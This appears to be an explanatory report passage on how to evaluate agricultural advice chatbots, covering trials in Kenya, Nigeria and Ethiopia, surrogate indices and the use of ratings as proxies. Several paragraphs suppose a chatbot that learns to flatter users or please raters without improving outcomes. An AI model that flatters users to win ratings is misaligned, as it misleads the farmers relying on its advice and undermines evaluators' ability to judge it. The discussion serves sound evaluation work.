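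The trial in Nigeria has satisfaction and trust as primary outcomes alongside yield and gross margin (revenue minus costs such as seed and fertiliser). Satisfaction and trust could easily fall while yield and margin rise, or the reverse. A farmer who learns that fertiliser loses money in one year out of four may like the chatbot less but invest more wisely. The registration does not specify which result would count for more. The trial also has no group without a chatbot, so it can show whether explaining risk improves the advice but not whether the advice is better than none.

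The Kenyan team registered its trial three weeks before the planned start of the intervention, the Ethiopian team one day after the planned start, and the Nigerian team on the last day of a planned two-week intervention. All three registered before the most important harvests, so their plans can still limit selective reporting of yields. Late registration does less to prevent selective reporting of anything the researchers saw in the first weeks, such as farmers' initial reactions to the chatbot.

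### Where AI differs from earlier advice services

Unlike a recorded phone message, the model behind a chatbot can change without any decision by the people who built the service. J-PAL's *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* points out that companies refine most commercial models constantly, so evaluators should expect performance to change.

One remedy is to use the same version throughout the trial. This makes the result easy to interpret, but farmers miss out on improvements, the supplier may withdraw the model, and the ministry may be unable to buy the tested version when the trial ends. The other is to test the service with its updates, recording which version wrote each answer and putting the same test questions to every new version. This suits a ministry that will buy a regularly updated service, but the trial's single result combines the effects of several versions.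 Delaying updates at random, as in a test for novelty effects, would help separate those effects but require a larger trial. The UK government's *Guidance on the impact evaluation of AI interventions* recommends plans that can cope with such changes to the service.

Control farmers may use other AI assistants, and a general-purpose chatbot may give nearly the same advice as the one in the trial. Extension trials had a milder form of this problem, since control farmers could always ask a neighbour. Suppose 70% of farmers offered the ministry's chatbot use some AI adviser, compared with 30% of control farmers, and all the advisers are equally good. The difference in use is only 40 percentage points, so the trial needs about three times as many farmers as it would if no control farmer used AI.

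The researchers can't fix this by forbidding AI, because people may refuse to take part. They should record which assistants both groups use and report the gain over what farmers already had. This is the right quantity for a ministry, but it will be smaller than the gain over no AI and so harder to detect. The researchers could instead work where few people use AI. Chen and colleagues chose a hospital with mainly rural patients partly for this reason. The effect is easier to detect in such places, but it may not apply to cities, or to the same villages in three years. In 60 Decibels' Kenyan survey, 83% of Farmer.Chat users said they had never had access to a similar service before, so control farmers in Kenya may still have few alternatives.

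Users' ratings and complaints can also change the product during the trial. According to a 2026 amendment in the AEA RCT Registry, the Kenyan researchers have added two treatments within the 300 chatbot villages. A random 100 villages get extra sign-up sessions, another 100 get meetings where users share experiences and give feedback to Digital Green, and the remaining 100 get neither. If Digital Green improves the app in response to the meetings, users in all 300 villages will get the improvement. The comparison between villages will show the effect of attending a meeting, but not how much the feedback improved the app.

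The additions also make the main result harder to apply. A ministry that would buy only the chatbot should look at the 100 villages that got it without extra sessions. Comparing these with the 300 villages that never got the chatbot raises the smallest detectable effect from 0.11 to about 0.16 SD.

If the developer trains its model on ratings during the trial, the chatbot may learn to please participants while the researchers are measuring how pleased they are. The developer can prevent this by keeping the trial's ratings out of training until the trial ends, although the chatbot will then improve more slowly. If the developer will train on ratings after the purchase, the ministry has to keep measuring harvests in a random sample of villages, because a good trial result may not last.

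### When a harvest is too long to wait

A maize trial takes at least one season, and by then the chatbot may run on a different model. IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* reports that some people in the social sector want to abandon randomised trials of AI for this reason, and argues that this would be a mistake. The ministry doesn't need to wait for a harvest to choose between two wordings of a reply. But a contract for half a million farmers may run for years, so one or two seasons is a reasonable wait before deciding on it. Several other designs reduce the cost or the delay.

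Researchers can reduce the cost of a trial by measuring outcomes accurately for only a random part of the sample. Suppose a trial of a farming chatbot includes 6,000 farmers. After the harvest, the researchers phone all of them at $3 each and weigh the harvests of a random 1,000 at $40 each. This costs $58,000, compared with $240,000 for weighing every harvest. By phone, farmers with the chatbot report harvesting 60 kg more on average than control farmers. Among the 1,000, the reported difference is 55 kg but the weighed difference is 25 kg, so reports overstate the gain by 30 kg. The corrected estimate for all 6,000 is therefore 60 − 30 = 30 kg. The correction has its own margin of error, which is smallest when the farmers who report the largest harvests are mostly those whose harvests weigh the most.

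Using records that an organisation already keeps takes even less work. Chen and colleagues had hospital records for every completed visit, but patients answered the survey after only 13% of visits. Calculated from the published counts, the response rate was 11.0% for patients with chatbot access and 13.5% for control patients of the same doctors. Patients with access reported lower satisfaction, but the researchers treat the survey results cautiously because the response rates differed.

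Another approach is to predict the final outcome from early indicators. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early results into one prediction. For maize, a simple version works like this:

1. In older data, the researchers find that each additional recommended practice goes with 40 kg more maize per hectare.
2. Two months into the new trial, farmers with the chatbot follow 0.5 more practices on average than control farmers.
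3. The predicted gain is 0.5 × 40 = 20 kg per hectare.

With several indicators, the researchers multiply the effect on each by its own weight in the older data and add up the results.

The method requires a fair comparison in the new trial, which the lottery provides. It also assumes that the chatbot affects harvests only through the early indicators. If it also helps farmers save a crop from armyworm in the third month, the prediction will miss that benefit. Finally, practices must predict harvests in the trial as they did in the older data, which may not be true if the older data come from a wet decade and the trial takes place in a drought.

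Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training experiment. They set aside the later results from one site, Riverside, and used data from three other sites to learn how early results predict later ones. Six quarters of data were enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller than that of the direct measurement. But early employment is an early measurement of the same outcome, so this result is no reason to expect that users' early opinions of a chatbot predict a different outcome, such as the size of their harvest months later.

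The method did less well in nine long trials in development economics. In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) found that it underestimated positive effects in those trials by 0.05 SD on average. An error that size would hide more than half of the 0.08 SD gain the ministry hopes to find in its trial.

Treating the prediction as a lower limit, as Bernard and colleagues suggest, isn't always safe, because the prediction can also be too high. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) explains how this can happen. Suppose farmers who improved their practices in the past often bought irrigation pumps later. In the older data, the extra maize from the pumps would look like an effect of the practices, so the prediction would be too high for farmers without pumps.

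Technology companies have tested early indicators on a much larger scale. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, used 200 Netflix experiments to compare predictions from the first 14 days with results after 63 days. The two led to the same conclusion about 95% of the time. However, about 79% of the 63-day results showed no significant effect, so always predicting "no effect" would have been right that often. The early predictions identified only 65% of the changes that the 63-day results would have supported, but they never supported a change that turned out to be significantly harmful.

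At a workshop, 26 specialists, mostly from online platforms, concluded that early and late effects rarely point in opposite directions. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report that changes to the quality of content are one of the exceptions. Facebook, for example, switched off some of its measures against clickbait and similar content for a random group of users. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. An assistant that flatters its users could follow the same pattern. The platforms mostly measure activity and revenue, so agreement between their early and late results doesn't show that either tracks users' welfare.

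### Turning ratings into estimates

If past trials recorded both ratings and harvests, an evaluator can work out how much extra maize a higher rating has meant. Suppose four versions of the chatbot have each been through a trial against the same printed guide:

| | Rating above the guide, out of 5 | Effect on yield |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | +0.2 | +1% |
| Version 2 | +0.4 | +3% |
| Version 3 | +0.6 | +2% |
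| Version 4 | +0.8 | +4% |

The best-fitting line is

effect on yield = 0.5% + 4% × rating lead

If version 5 leads the guide by 0.7 points, the predicted yield gain is 3.3%. But with only four trials, the 95% interval for that prediction runs from about −1.6% to 8.2%. Even in this favourable example, where the versions with higher ratings mostly did better, the ministry can't rule out that version 5 reduces yields.

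Many more trials would narrow the interval. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix used 123 past experiments to test a new short-term measure for its product decisions, then adopted the measure. No farm chatbot has a comparable record of trials. Ministries and charities could build such a record together by publishing the ratings from every trial alongside its measured effects.

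Chance can also make ratings look more informative than they are. If the lottery happens to put more cheerful and successful farmers in the chatbot group, both its ratings and its harvests will be higher. Across many small trials, ratings and harvests would then be correlated even if the chatbots did nothing. Sigerson and colleagues describe a solution that involves randomly splitting the farmers in each trial and taking the ratings from one half and the harvests from the other. Each half has fewer farmers, so both estimates are less precise.

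The relationship also stops holding when developers pursue the rating itself. One workshop participant gave the example of a platform where people who are active after seven days tend to stay. If the platform then sends everyone a notification on the seventh day, more people will be active that day, but they won't necessarily stay. Similarly, if version 6 of the chatbot has learned to compliment farmers on their questions, the line from versions 1 to 4 no longer applies. The evaluator has to repeat the full trial periodically, and always after a change that could raise ratings without helping farmers more.

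### When a survey is enough

A deployer can find out what annoys its users by asking them, without a control group. Of the 164 farmers who told 60 Decibels that they hadn't understood everything in Farmer.Chat's answers, 37% said the language was too difficult. Others complained that they needed to buy mobile data to use the chatbot. Digital Green can act on these complaints without knowing the chatbot's effect on yields.

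*Pezego-HITL* (2026), a paper about an advice system for farmers in Ghana, includes a survey of 36 farmers. They reported poor network connections and asked for voice messages and local languages such as Twi, which is good evidence of what the designers should fix. Most also estimated that the system had saved much of their harvest. The paper concludes from the survey that the system has a "direct positive impact on farmers' livelihoods", but supporting that claim would require a comparison with farmers who didn't have the system.

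A survey is also enough when users can check the result immediately, as with a spreadsheet formula, or when their enjoyment is the aim, as with a chatbot used for half an hour of company.

Sometimes a wrong decision costs less than a trial. A charity that offers 200 farmers a chatbot at $2 each per year spends $400 a year, so it would be foolish to spend $58,000 on a trial to find out whether they harvest more. If bad advice could do little damage, the charity can survey the farmers and stop offering the chatbot if they dislike it. If they like it, the charity can tell its donors so, but it should not claim that the chatbot has raised yields.
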